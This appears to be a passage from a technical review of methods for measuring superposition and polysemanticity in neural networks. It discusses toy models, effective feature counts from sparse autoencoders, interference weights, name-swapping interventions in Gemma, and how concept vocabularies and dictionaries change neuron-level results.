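We can't use total capacity to tell the linear solution from harmful crowding. In the linear solution, $W^\top W$ is a projection matrix, so each feature's capacity equals its squared length and the capacities add up to $m$. The capacities also add up to $m$ in a network full of interfering antipodal pairs.

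### What robustness training removes

A measure of superposition can also fall because the network has stopped storing some features. Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), used a ReLU model with 100 features and 20 hidden units to study adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors. They claimed that more superposition makes the network less robust to these inputs and that training it to be robust reduces superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, attributes this reduction to the network storing fewer features.

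Elimadi trained the same kind of network with and without adversarial examples at four sparsity levels. The networks trained with them dropped more features at every level, but Elimadi had chosen these levels because the difference appeared consistently there. Elimadi therefore ran a second experiment with features labelled in advance, multiplying 30 by 6 to make them robust and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them fragile. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 fragile features at all four levels, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest.

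This experiment clearly shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by removing features, but its design makes the result almost inevitable. An attack can move an input by about a tenth of the average input's length. At 90% sparsity, about three strong features are active at a time, with values between 5.4 and 6, so an attack can change a value by nearly 1. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2. Dropping it adds a squared error of at most 0.04, while an attack on it could cause an error of nearly 1. Whether adversarial training removes features as selectively in a real classifier remains untested.

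Elimadi measures superposition by the total squared length of the feature directions divided by the number of hidden units. This measure would also fall if every direction became shorter but the angles between them stayed the same. The number of stored features is more informative. After adversarial training, the second network still stores 30 features in 20 dimensions, so it still has superposition, though less than before.

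### Measurements that separate the causes

Scores based on activating inputs don't distinguish these causes, and they can also make a neuron appear to mix concepts when there is a simpler explanation. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs which seem to involve several concepts may share a word form. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and texts about money may only be detecting the word.

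If we know the feature directions, we can separate the causes in a toy model by adding up the capacities, comparing each feature's reconstruction alone and in context, and retraining with a wider layer.

| Cause | Total capacity | Reconstruction in context | Effect of a wider layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few dimensions | Close to $m$ | Worse than alone | Sharing ends once each feature can have its own dimension |
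| Chance collisions | Below both $m$ and the number of features | Worse than alone if paired features coincide | Shared neurons decline in proportion to $1/m$ |
| Correlated features | Close to $m$ | Better than alone | Overlap fades as more features get their own dimensions |
| Rotated orthogonal features | Equal to the number of features | Same as alone | Neurons can stay mixed |

Unused capacity is the most useful sign of chance collisions. In the network with 256 features and 256 neurons, if 64 neurons each hold two features, those 128 features have a capacity of 1/2 each and the other 128 have a capacity of 1 each. The total is 192, so 64 dimensions are unused. The paired features meet both conditions for superposition, since they overlap and the decoder can recover them, but there are only 128 of them, so the packing degree is 0.5.

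The width test should measure how many features share neurons, rather than what percentage of neurons are monosemantic. In another toy model, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising with width, but their percentage peaked at one neuron per feature. Someone who measured only the percentage could conclude that widening the model past that point had made more features share neurons.

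Lecomte and colleagues suggest duplicating a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights, and continuing training. They hope each copy would then take over one of the features, which might work without knowing the feature directions. They propose this to remove incidental polysemanticity, but it could also test whether a neuron's polysemanticity is incidental, because the copies should be less likely to separate if the features share a neuron for a benefit such as constructive interference. However, duplicating a neuron adds capacity to the layer, so a successful split would not prove that the original layer had spare capacity.

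## Carrying superposition measures over to language models

The tests at the end of the last section start from feature directions that we can read off a weight matrix, but we don't have that matrix for a language model. The toy formulas need up to four things that we don't get from training: the direction of each feature, the number of features, how often features are active together, and the decoder that later layers apply.

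The decoder is easy to overlook. Suppose a later layer reads feature $i$ along a direction $v_i$ of its own. Shi and colleagues split the reading into three parts:

$$v_i \cdot h = (v_i \cdot w_i) f_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (v_i \cdot w_j) f_j + v_i \cdot \xi,$$

where $\xi$ is the part of the activation vector that the features don't explain. The middle sum is the interference. It depends on the overlap between $v_i$ and the other features' directions, which equals the overlap between feature directions only if the layer reads each feature along the feature's own direction. The toy model's tied decoder does this, but a trained layer need not. For evenly spread directions and uncorrelated features of equal variance, a tied linear readout has $d/m$ times the error of the best linear readout. With 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, the sizes in one experiment below, the factor is 28.

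The sum also includes the feature values, so an overlap matters only on inputs where the other feature is active. A later layer may use a feature without recovering its value accurately, so a recovery score can miss a feature that affects the output.

### Effective features from an SAE

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use the latents of an SAE as the features. They run many inputs through a layer, record the activation $z_{i,s}$ of latent $i$ on input $s$, and calculate each latent's share of the total:

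$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j \sum_s |z_{j,s}|}, \qquad F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}.$$

$F$ is the entropy-based effective count that we earlier applied to concept scores, and $N$ is the width of the layer. Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. On this reading, a layer is in superposition when $\psi$ exceeds 1. The measure describes a whole layer and gives no value for a single neuron.

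The formula does not fully support this interpretation, because entropy measures how evenly the latents share the activation, not how many dimensions they need. For example, two independent features with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have an $F$ of 1.4, but storing both without overlap takes two dimensions.

$F$ can't exceed the number of latents in use, so if the latents are real features and $F$ is above $N$, some of their directions must overlap. But overlap is also possible when $F$ is below $N$. Bereska and colleagues mention a network with 1,000 features, most of them rarely active, for which $F$ might be only 50. If the layer had 100 neurons, $\psi$ would be 0.5, which seems well short of superposition, even though the layer would hold ten features per dimension. This weakness matters because toy models most readily store rare features in superposition.

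### Checking the count on toy models

To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that each compress 20 features into 5 neurons, with sparsity ranging from 0.1% to 99.9%. They calculated reference values from each model's weights. For each model, they also trained an SAE with 40 latents on 10,000 of its activation vectors and computed $\psi$ from the SAE alone. The correlation between $\psi$ and the reference values was 0.94.

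They also tried a simpler measure, the total squared length of the feature directions divided by the layer's width, which Elimadi used in the robustness experiments. It worked as well as the entropy count on the toy models' own weights, where both had a correlation of 0.99. It failed on the SAE's weights, giving values between 0.1 and 0.7 when values from 1 to 4 were expected.

The correlation of 0.94 was measured on networks with known features, a check that few measures in this section have had. But the reference values describe the weights rather than how many features a decoder can recover. Correlation also ignores scale, so a count that was always double the reference value would have scored the same. And the SAE had twice as many latents as there were features, whereas nobody knows how large a dictionary a language model needs.

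The agreement broke down under several conditions:

- A very strong sparsity penalty suppressed features.
- The dictionary was too small to hold all the features.
- The dictionary was so large that it split single features into several latents.
- The toy model was too small or too large to train reliably.

A second experiment tested whether the count levels off as the dictionary grows. The network had 64 hidden neurons and had learned three tasks, each of which was to determine whether a group of four bits contains an odd number of ones. As the dictionary grew from half to 16 times the layer's width, the count levelled off with moderate sparsity penalties but kept rising with a weak one. The absolute count therefore depends partly on the SAE's settings, and Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing only networks analysed with identical settings.

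The researchers ran a more indirect check with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. One program reverses a sequence and originally uses 45 dimensions. When the researchers compressed the model into fewer dimensions, the effective count stayed at about 12. Compressing it below that width reduced the count and eventually destroyed the model's accuracy. A sorting program showed the same pattern, with an effective count of about 10. The match between the count and the width below which the models began to fail is encouraging. But these tasks keep most features active on most inputs, which leaves little room for superposition, so they don't test the count where it matters most.

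### Results on trained networks

The effective count can move in the opposite direction from polysemanticity. Dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, reduced the count by up to half in small networks. Marshall and Kirchner had earlier found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because the network spreads features across several neurons so that they aren't lost when one is switched off. Bereska and colleagues suggest that these redundant copies take up capacity, so the network drops other features. They didn't measure polysemanticity in the individual neurons of their own networks, so this remains a plausible explanation of two separate results.

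Adversarial training had no consistent effect on the number of features either. In image networks, it as much as doubled the number for problems with two classes and reduced it by up to 60% for problems with ten. Wide networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. This is compatible with Elimadi's result that adversarial training removes features, since the toy networks in that study also had limited capacity.

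The only standard language model in the study is Pythia-70M, the smallest of the Pythia models. Bereska and colleagues used 20,000 text samples and existing SAEs with 32,768 latents. At the second MLP block, about 21,000 latents were active at least once. The paper's text gives an effective count of 5,600 for this block, but a figure caption gives 10,000 and describes it as 20 times the number of neurons.

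The "neurons" in that ratio are the 512 dimensions of the block's output, not its roughly 2,000 hidden units. The two counts are equivalent to roughly 11 and 20 effective features per output dimension. Neither measures how many features a hidden unit carries, because the SAE was trained on the output. The pattern across layers is probably more reliable than either number. The count peaks early, falls in the middle layers, and rises again before a final drop.

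### Overlap in the weights

Another approach avoids SAEs and measures overlap directly in a model's weights. A 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, a different group from the *NeuronScope* team, connects superposition with scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss falls as the model grows. According to Shi and colleagues, a geometric argument in this line of work predicts that loss falls in proportion to $1/m$ in one toy regime. Fits to real language models support a connection, but its mechanism is not yet established.

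We can see where $1/m$ comes from by averaging the bound on total overlap over all pairs of features. For $d$ directions of length 1, the average squared overlap is at least

$$\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)},$$

which is close to $1/m$ when there are many more features than dimensions. One active feature then adds a squared error of about $1/m$ to a typical other feature's tied reading, and doubling the width halves this error.

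To test such an argument on a trained model, a researcher has to choose vectors to represent the features. The vectors in the output matrix are an obvious choice, since there is one for every token in the model's vocabulary. But their average overlap is a poor measure of how training arranged them. With 50,000 tokens and 512 dimensions, the smallest possible average is 0.00193, while random directions average 0.00195. An average close to $1/m$ therefore can't distinguish an excellent arrangement from a random one.

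A much higher average is more informative because it shows that some vectors cluster. The overlap may still be useful, as it is for correlated features.

The choice of tokens as features is harder to defend. The Pythia models clearly represent the property "written in French", but it isn't a token, so the output matrix has no vector for it. Tokens also exclude each other, since exactly one comes next at each position, whereas a text can have many properties at once. Overlap between token vectors therefore reflects the model's final step and may not carry over to the features in its middle layers. This overlap describes a layer, and calculating it doesn't test whether tokens are the right units.

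### Evidence from a single neuron's weights

The measures so far describe whole layers, but Gurnee and colleagues proposed an indicator of superposition for individual neurons, which multiplies the length of a neuron's input-weight vector by its bias. The reasoning is the same as for the pentagon, where a negative bias removes interference and longer vectors restore the signal.

A simplified example shows how quickly the product grows as more features share the space. Suppose $n$ feature directions of length 1 are evenly spaced around a circle, and a neuron should output 1 for its own feature and 0 when only another feature is active. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between neighbouring directions, the neuron needs a weight vector of length $1/(1-c)$ and a bias of $-c/(1-c)$.

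| Features in the plane | Length of the weights | Bias | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 10 | 5.2 | −4.2 | −22 |
| 20 | 20.4 | −19.4 | −397 |

Gurnee and colleagues calculated the product of input weight norm and bias for every neuron in their seven Pythia models, and found that early layers combined large weights with strongly negative biases far more than later layers. They concluded that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest. This is consistent with the compound-word neurons they found in early layers and with the early peak in effective features in Pythia-70M.

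However, a neuron can have the same sign without any crowding. A neuron that detects only the phrase "prime factors" must stay inactive when just one of the two words is present, and a negative bias is the simplest way to do that. The product is therefore better for comparing layers than for deciding whether a particular neuron is polysemantic. It is supported mainly by an idealised construction and its agreement with the compound-word neurons, which is weaker evidence than a test on networks with known features. It also can't be calculated for the MLP blocks of Llama and Gemma models, because those blocks have no biases.

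#### Counting the latents that load on a neuron

An SAE trained on the activations of the hidden units gives a more direct way to count the features on a neuron. Row $k$ of its decoder matrix contains the loading of neuron $k$ on every latent, just as a row of $W$ does in a toy model. The participation ratio of this row gives an effective count of the neuron's features.

The count of features per neuron needs a baseline, because even a dictionary of random directions gives a very large count. If the loadings in a neuron's row follow a normal distribution, their participation ratio is about a third of the number of latents. For a dictionary of 32,768 latents, that is nearly 11,000 features on every neuron.

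Even in a trained dictionary, many tiny loadings can inflate the count, as tiny scores did for concepts. It helps to account for how much each latent varies. If the latents are uncorrelated, latent $i$ contributes $D_{ki}^2\,\mathrm{Var}(z_i)$ to the variance of the neuron's reconstructed activation, where $D_{ki}$ is the loading. Using these contributions in place of the squared loadings reduces the influence of latents that are almost never active. As with the other effective counts, though, the neuron can look monosemantic even if a rare second feature activates it strongly, because that feature contributes little variance.

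This count describes a neuron, and we could test it fairly easily. In a toy model with a ReLU on its hidden layer, we know how many features each neuron carries, so we could train an SAE on that layer and check whether the count from its decoder matches. We can't get such counts for MLP neurons from the Pythia-70M SAEs in the study by Bereska and colleagues, because those SAEs were trained on the outputs of MLP and attention blocks and on the residual stream.

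### When overlap changes the output

How much two directions overlap does not determine how often the overlap causes errors. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies this through the connections between features. Multiplying the weights along the path from one feature to another gives a "virtual weight", the effect of the first on the second. When features share dimensions, some virtual weights serve no purpose and exist only because the directions overlap. The note's term for these is "interference weights".

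In the basic toy model, the virtual weights are the entries of $W^\top W$. The task is to reproduce each feature, so the diagonal entries are useful and the rest are interference.

Olah and colleagues consider two main definitions. The first compares each virtual weight with the ideal weight the network would have if every feature had enough room. The second sets one virtual weight to zero and measures the change in the loss, where a rise means the weight was useful.

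The pentagon shows how little the size of an overlap tells us by the second definition. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 and is active on 5% of inputs, and the ReLU decoder has no bias. Consider the reading of the first feature:

- A neighbouring feature has an overlap of 0.31 with it. This causes an error whenever the neighbour is active alone. Removing that one weight lowers the average squared error by about 0.0047.
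- A feature two steps away has an overlap of −0.81. When that feature is active alone, the ReLU removes the negative reading, so there is no error. The weight does harm mainly when both features are active, and removing it lowers the error by only about 0.0010.

The larger overlap therefore does about a fifth as much harm as the smaller one. Capacity uses only squared overlaps, so by that measure the larger overlap would be the more harmful of the two.

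Olah and colleagues found a related pattern when they trained a toy model on two sets of 100 features that never occur together. The weights between the two sets varied more than those within each set and included very large negative values. The ReLU makes these negative overlaps harmless, as it does for antipodal pairs.

#### Telling useful weights from interference

Olah and colleagues also trained pairs of toy models from different random starting points, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Comparing two models could therefore help identify interference, although with language models researchers would first have to match up their features.

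In that experiment, one could almost have separated useful weights from interference weights by size. This was harder in a second toy model, which had to compute a sparse random set of connections between 128 features using 16 dimensions, because its useful and interference weights overlapped in size. The researchers had seen the same problem in a small language model, where a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, had useful connections no larger than some of its apparent interference. Ignoring small weights is therefore not enough to remove interference.

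Measuring the effect of every weight on the loss is impractical for large models, because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features at each end of a connection give 100 trillion virtual weights. The note tests four cheaper signs on toy models:

1. the size of the weight
2. its average effect on the target feature
3. the same effect, with more emphasis on cases where the target is large
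4. how often the weight has any effect

These signs looked more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit to the loss they preserved than by how many useful weights they found, so most of the missed weights presumably matter little. Olah and colleagues suggest checking the signs in a large model by measuring the true effect of a small sample of weights.

They describe the work as very preliminary. The experiments use only toy models, where they could calculate each weight's effect exactly. The measure describes a connection between two features, so it is more specific than a score for a layer, but it does not directly rate either feature or any neuron.

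### Intervening on nearly orthogonal features

If overlap causes harmful interference in a language model, reducing the overlap should make it easier to change one feature without disturbing the others. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tested this with Gemma 2 2B. They fine-tuned an SAE with 65,536 latents, adding a penalty on the squared overlaps between its decoder directions. They then froze these directions, inserted the SAE halfway through the model so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematical problems. They did this at four penalty strengths, including zero.

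A theoretical result motivated the experiment. Suppose an intervention changes one feature by $\delta$. Under a linear model, and averaged over features, the expected squared difference between the ideal output probabilities and the actual ones is at most

$$\tfrac12 \|A\|^2 (d-1)\,\mu\,(K\sigma^2 + \delta^2).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average squared overlap, $K$ is the number of active features, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of their values, and $\|A\|$ is the greatest factor by which the output map can stretch a vector. Less overlap lowers this upper bound on the mismatch. But the bound only limits how large the mismatch can be, and it assumes that the model reads each feature along the feature's own direction. In a simulation with 12 features in 8 dimensions, less overlap reduced the mismatch, though the bounds were not tight.

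The penalty can't make so many directions close to orthogonal as a group. For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, each direction's squared overlaps with all the others must add up to at least 27.4 on average, and random directions give 28.4. The penalty can, however, remove the extra overlap that trained SAEs have because some of their latents point in similar directions. Overlap among active latents fell steadily as the penalty increased. But at the strictest setting the SAE also used only about two-thirds as many latents as it did without a penalty, and fewer directions can be spread further apart.

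#### Swapping names

Miller and colleagues identified 12 latents that each represent a man's first name and chose 30 mathematical problems about men. Whenever the latent for one name became active, they turned it off and activated another name's latent. Trying every pair of names on every problem gave 3,960 tests.

The edited model used the new name in 62.2% of tests with no penalty and in 74.9% with the strictest penalty. The old name almost always disappeared in both cases. A similar experiment on Llama 3.2 1B found the same trend for inserting new names, and the two strictest settings were also better at removing old names.

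Miller and colleagues found that accuracy stayed between 60% and 66% for every penalty and every intervention strength they tried. As they acknowledge, this is weak evidence about interference, because the name of the person in a problem doesn't affect the arithmetic.

They therefore used two further measures. Text overlap (ROUGE-L recall) is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that the edited and unedited answers share in the same order, divided by the length of the unedited answer. Latent shift (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much the distribution of active latents changes. Less interference should give higher text overlap and a smaller latent shift. The table gives averages, with confidence intervals in brackets.

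| Concept and measure | No penalty | Strictest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Names: text overlap | 0.763 (0.756–0.771) | 0.773 (0.766–0.779) |
| Names: latent shift | 0.222 (0.219–0.225) | 0.214 (0.211–0.217) |
| Animals: text overlap | 0.761 (0.741–0.774) | 0.819 (0.803–0.835) |
| Animals: latent shift | 0.259 (0.248–0.272) | 0.246 (0.234–0.259) |
| Locations: text overlap | 0.898 (0.879–0.914) | 0.894 (0.879–0.905) |
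| Locations: latent shift | 0.236 (0.202–0.269) | 0.182 (0.167–0.198) |

The paper claims significant improvements on both measures for names and a significantly smaller latent shift for all three kinds of concept. The intervals support this only in part. They are clearly separate for latent shift on names and locations and for text overlap on animals, but they overlap in the other three rows. The paper's text also credits locations with the gain in text overlap that its tables show for animals. Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so a direct comparison on the same problems would be more informative.

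The results with weaker penalties count more strongly against the idea that less overlap means less interference. The weakest penalty reduced overlap between latents, but for names both measures were worse than with no penalty, with text overlap falling to 0.746 and latent shift rising to 0.254. Miller and colleagues accept that the results at intermediate settings are inconclusive.

Both measures would also give a perfect score to an intervention with no effect, so they make sense only alongside the success rate. For names, a better method is to compare the edited answer with a copy of the original answer in which the new name replaces the old one. A perfectly isolated edit should produce exactly that text, so this comparison would reward a successful swap and still penalise any other changes.

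These experiments are reasonable evidence that a model trained around less-overlapping latents is easier to edit. They don't measure interference in the original Gemma, because each penalty produced a different fine-tuned model. The intervention measures apply to individual latents, and Miller and colleagues averaged the results over a group of concepts. Researchers could calculate these measures in any model with an SAE, but nobody knows the true level of interference to check them against.

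### Features without a single direction

All the geometric measures above assume that each feature has one direction. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that some quantities in language models vary along curves and that some concepts occupy several dimensions. Bereska and colleagues list circular representations of time among the cases their count doesn't handle properly.

Suppose a model stores the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle, in a plane that no other feature uses. If we treat each day as a separate feature, each has a capacity of 2/7, and seven features appear to share two dimensions. We could instead treat the day of the week as one feature with a two-dimensional value, in which case nothing interferes with it. The ordinary capacity formula can't describe such a feature because it requires a single $w_i$ for each feature.

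Other measures also depend on this choice. If an SAE uses one latent for each day, the seven latents, when equally active, add as much to the effective count as seven unrelated features would. A nonlinear decoder could identify all seven days from the two coordinates, so the packing degree for the plane would be 3.5 if we count each day as a feature and 0.5 if we count them all as one.

For features that fill flat subspaces, we can measure the overlap between subspaces instead of directions. If the columns of $B_i$ and $B_j$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the sum of the squared entries of $B_i^\top B_j$ is 0 when the subspaces are orthogonal and, for two planes, 2 when they coincide. Curved features are harder to measure because a single number, such as a date, may determine the position along a curve that bends through many dimensions, and it isn't obvious whether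 that feature should count as using one dimension or all of them. Shi and colleagues note that the existing evidence doesn't establish how common such features are, so we can't yet estimate how much of a language model the one-direction measures describe correctly.

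## How the concept vocabulary changes the result

Suppose a neuron fires for knives, forks, spoons and dice, and for nothing else. A researcher who scores it against a list containing those four words will count four concepts. A list with only "cutlery" and "dice" gives two. A list with "cutlery" but no word for dice gives one, so the neuron looks monosemantic.

A score's concept vocabulary is the set of concepts it can detect. It may be a list of labels, a set of text prompts or the latents of an SAE. It also depends on the probe data (the images or text run through the network), which determines which concepts can appear, and on the embedding model, which determines which ones look alike.

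### Counting at every distance

We can report a neuron's concept count as a curve across levels of detail instead of choosing one level. To build the curve, we start with the finest concepts available, repeatedly merge the two closest groups, and record how many groups remain at each distance.

The distances in the table are invented for illustration. Knives and forks are 0.4 apart, spoons are 0.5 from both, and dice are 0.7 from all cutlery. Cats and cars are also 0.7 apart.

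| Merge groups closer than | Knives, forks, spoons, dice | Knives, forks, spoons | Cats, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a distance of 0.30, the cutlery neuron has more concepts than the neuron for cats and cars, but at 0.60 it has fewer. Two researchers who picked different distances could disagree about which neuron is more polysemantic. The curves show why, and they distinguish the cutlery neuron, whose concepts are facets of one thing, from the cats and cars neuron, whose concepts are unrelated.

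The distances still come from an embedding model. Going by the similarities that Filus and Pokuciński measured, unrelated images are on average 0.48 apart under CLIP and 0.93 apart under DINOv3. Merging at a distance of 0.60 would therefore combine most unrelated images under CLIP but few under DINOv3. Expressing the distance as a fraction of the typical distance between unrelated concepts would be better. Even then, the curve can't include a concept, such as dice, if the vocabulary has no word for it.

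### The same neurons with different images

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used Network Dissection to label the same neurons twice in a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. They first used ADE20k, with about 20,000 images, and then Pascal, with about 10,000. Both datasets are part of Broden, the collection Network Dissection originally used.

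Of the 123 neurons that passed the IoU threshold of 0.04 on both ADE20k and Pascal, 60 received very different labels according to the paper's main text, or 69 according to its supplement. One neuron was labeled a pool-table detector with ADE20k (IoU 0.07) and a horse detector with Pascal (IoU 0.17).

Both labels could be right if the neuron responds to both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by scoring each of the 69 neurons against both of its labels. Only 7 passed the threshold for both, so the researchers concluded that polysemanticity did not explain the differences.

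That conclusion is too strong, because a real response to a rare concept can fall below the threshold. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. If a dog fills 5% of each image it appears in, dogs cover 0.025% of ADE20k's pixels. A neuron's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, so even a neuron that fires on every dog pixel has an IoU of at most 0.05. A neuron that fires on only three quarters of the dog pixels falls below the threshold.

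The comparison also changes the images and the list of labels together. Some labels differ only in wording, such as "autobus" and "bus", and the paper counts these as agreement.

Another of their experiments keeps the words fixed. For each of 32 concepts labelled in both datasets, they trained a linear classifier on one layer's activations and used its weights as the concept's direction. The classifiers worked well on both datasets, but the two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1. The same word can therefore lead to almost unrelated directions when the images change. (Several directions may detect a concept equally well, so this does not prove that the classifiers learned different things.)

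### The BERT illusion

The same problem occurs with text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early Google language model that can turn a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. For a chosen coordinate, they read the ten sentences with the highest values in each of four collections of text.

The top sentences for coordinate 221 differed between text collections. Those from Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets or bags. Anyone who used only one collection would have found a single convincing concept, but which concept they found would have depended on the collection. Each coordinate had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

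The researchers also tested random directions and random sets of sentences. Two people judged each set, and the table shows how often both found a pattern.

| Sentences shown | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top ten for a coordinate | 20 of 25 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 27 of 33 |
| Ten random sentences | 4 of 29 |

A clear pattern in the top sentences is therefore no evidence that the direction has a special role in the network. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences with the highest values along almost any direction come from a small region of the space and resemble each other. The four collections occupy different regions, so each produces its own pattern.

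The count also varied with who judged the sentences. One judge found 1.6 patterns per direction and another found 0.56, though the judges didn't all see the same directions.

Some patterns held across collections. The researchers divided each coordinate's values into five bands and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one band to the next. It did for 23% to 30% of coordinate–word pairs within a single collection and for 1.9% of pairs in all four. Chance would produce 1.7% in one collection and almost none in all four.

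These coordinates belong to a hidden state with no privileged basis, so we expect them to behave like random directions. MLP neurons might do better than random directions, but their top inputs also depend on the text available, as with the Pythia neuron that seemed to detect German spelling.

### Different concept lists

Oikarinen and Weng tested three concept lists with their method, which explains a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. They measured the correlation between predicted and actual activations in the last stage of ResNet-50.

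| Concept list | Number of concepts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Class names, Broden labels and common nouns | 8,438 | 0.377 |
| Common English words | 20,000 | 0.356 |
| ImageNet class names | 1,000 | 0.338 |

The longest list did not give the best explanations. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that it is noisier and lacks some precise class names that help describe ImageNet images. The differences in scores are modest, but the scores measure how well the explanations predict activations, not how many concepts each neuron has.

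The same paper does report the average number of concepts per neuron, both for the dataset's own labels and for the SigLIP version, which uses a broader list:

| Stage of the network | ResNet-50, labels | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-18, labels | ResNet-18, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

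With the dataset's labels, ResNet-18 neurons have nearly twice as many concepts in the last stage as in the first. With SigLIP, the increase is only 16%. The measured increase in polysemanticity with depth can therefore be large or small, depending on the vocabulary.

This is probably because neurons in early layers respond to colours and textures, which are missing from lists of object or scene classes, so the method stops early. But the comparison also replaces human labels with SigLIP's outputs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the list.

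### Different embedding models

Changing the model that evaluates the images can affect the result more than changing the concept list. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced SigLIP with CLIP for writing the explanations, the correlation fell from 0.377 to 0.324, a larger drop than either alternative list caused.

They also changed the model that used the finished explanations to predict activations. With the original predictor, a larger SigLIP model closely related to the one that wrote the explanations, the SigLIP explanations scored 0.085 higher than the label-based ones. With CLIP, the gap was 0.042. Part of the original gap probably came from the similarity between the two SigLIP models, since related models may misrepresent a concept in the same way. CLIP is also a weaker predictor, which lowered both scores.

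The evidence on the Polysemanticity Index (PSI) is more worrying. Its text component, $D$, compares each cluster of image patches with a list of prompts. $D$ is the gap in similarity between the best and second-best prompts, averaged over the clusters. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* reports $D$ for 200 neurons with two CLIP text encoders. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.21, so one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. The test covers only $D$, so we don't know how much the full index would change.

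$D$ also depends on how detailed the prompt list is. A cluster of forks may match "fork" much better than any other prompt, but adding "cutlery" to the list shrinks the gap. Unless the researchers combined the six templates for each term, the two best prompts could be the same term in two different templates, with hardly any gap between them.

### Learned dictionaries are vocabularies too

An SAE doesn't need a written list of concepts, but its latents still form a vocabulary whose size someone has to choose. An SAE with more latents often replaces one latent with several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting.

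Suppose two features contribute equally to a neuron's activation, so its effective count is 2. If ten latents replace one of the features and split its contribution equally, the participation ratio rises to 3.6 and the entropy count to 6.3, although the neuron has not changed.

Feature splitting does not necessarily reveal finer features in the network. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues in which the data come from two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, so there are only two features to find. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents has a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two, because the extra latents let it fit the random variation within each cloud.

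A related problem, absorption, occurs when one concept includes another. Suppose a layer has one direction for cutlery and another for whatever distinguishes forks. A picture of a fork should activate a latent for each direction at strength 1, for a total sparsity penalty of 2. But the dictionary can reconstruct the same activation with a single fork latent that combines both directions. This reduces the penalty to 1, or to about 1.4 if every latent's direction must have length 1.

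If forks have their own latent, the "cutlery" latent may fire only for other cutlery. A neuron that responds to all cutlery would then load on both latents and appear to have two concepts. Shi and colleagues report that Chanin and colleagues found a real case in Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words beginning with S did not fire on "short", and a latent for that particular word carried the information instead.

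Narrow dictionaries have the opposite problem, because they can merge concepts that often occur together. The choice of width can therefore raise or lower the count, and no setting is obviously correct. Leask and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues also describe, trained a second SAE on the latent directions of a first one. The second SAE explained 55% of the variance in those directions using about four smaller components per latent, so latents are not necessarily basic units either.

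#### Training the dictionary again

The random starting weights can also change a dictionary. In one test, Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the latents in one dictionary had a counterpart in another trained from different starting weights. They counted two latents as counterparts if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, and several latents could share one counterpart.

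Shi and colleagues' survey also reports a less reassuring result, which is that some training methods produce different latents each time. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that fail to reappear are mostly rare and respond to surface features of the text, but together they span a similar space in each run. This suggests that each dictionary contains the same information but divides it up differently. A count of a neuron's latents could then change between runs even if the space they span does not.

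#### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much the usual evaluation scores depend on what a dictionary has learned. They fixed either the latents' directions or the encoder weights at random values and trained everything else. In a third version, they let the directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting value at or above 0.8.

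| Evaluation | Dictionaries with random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, rated automatically | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a named concept with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

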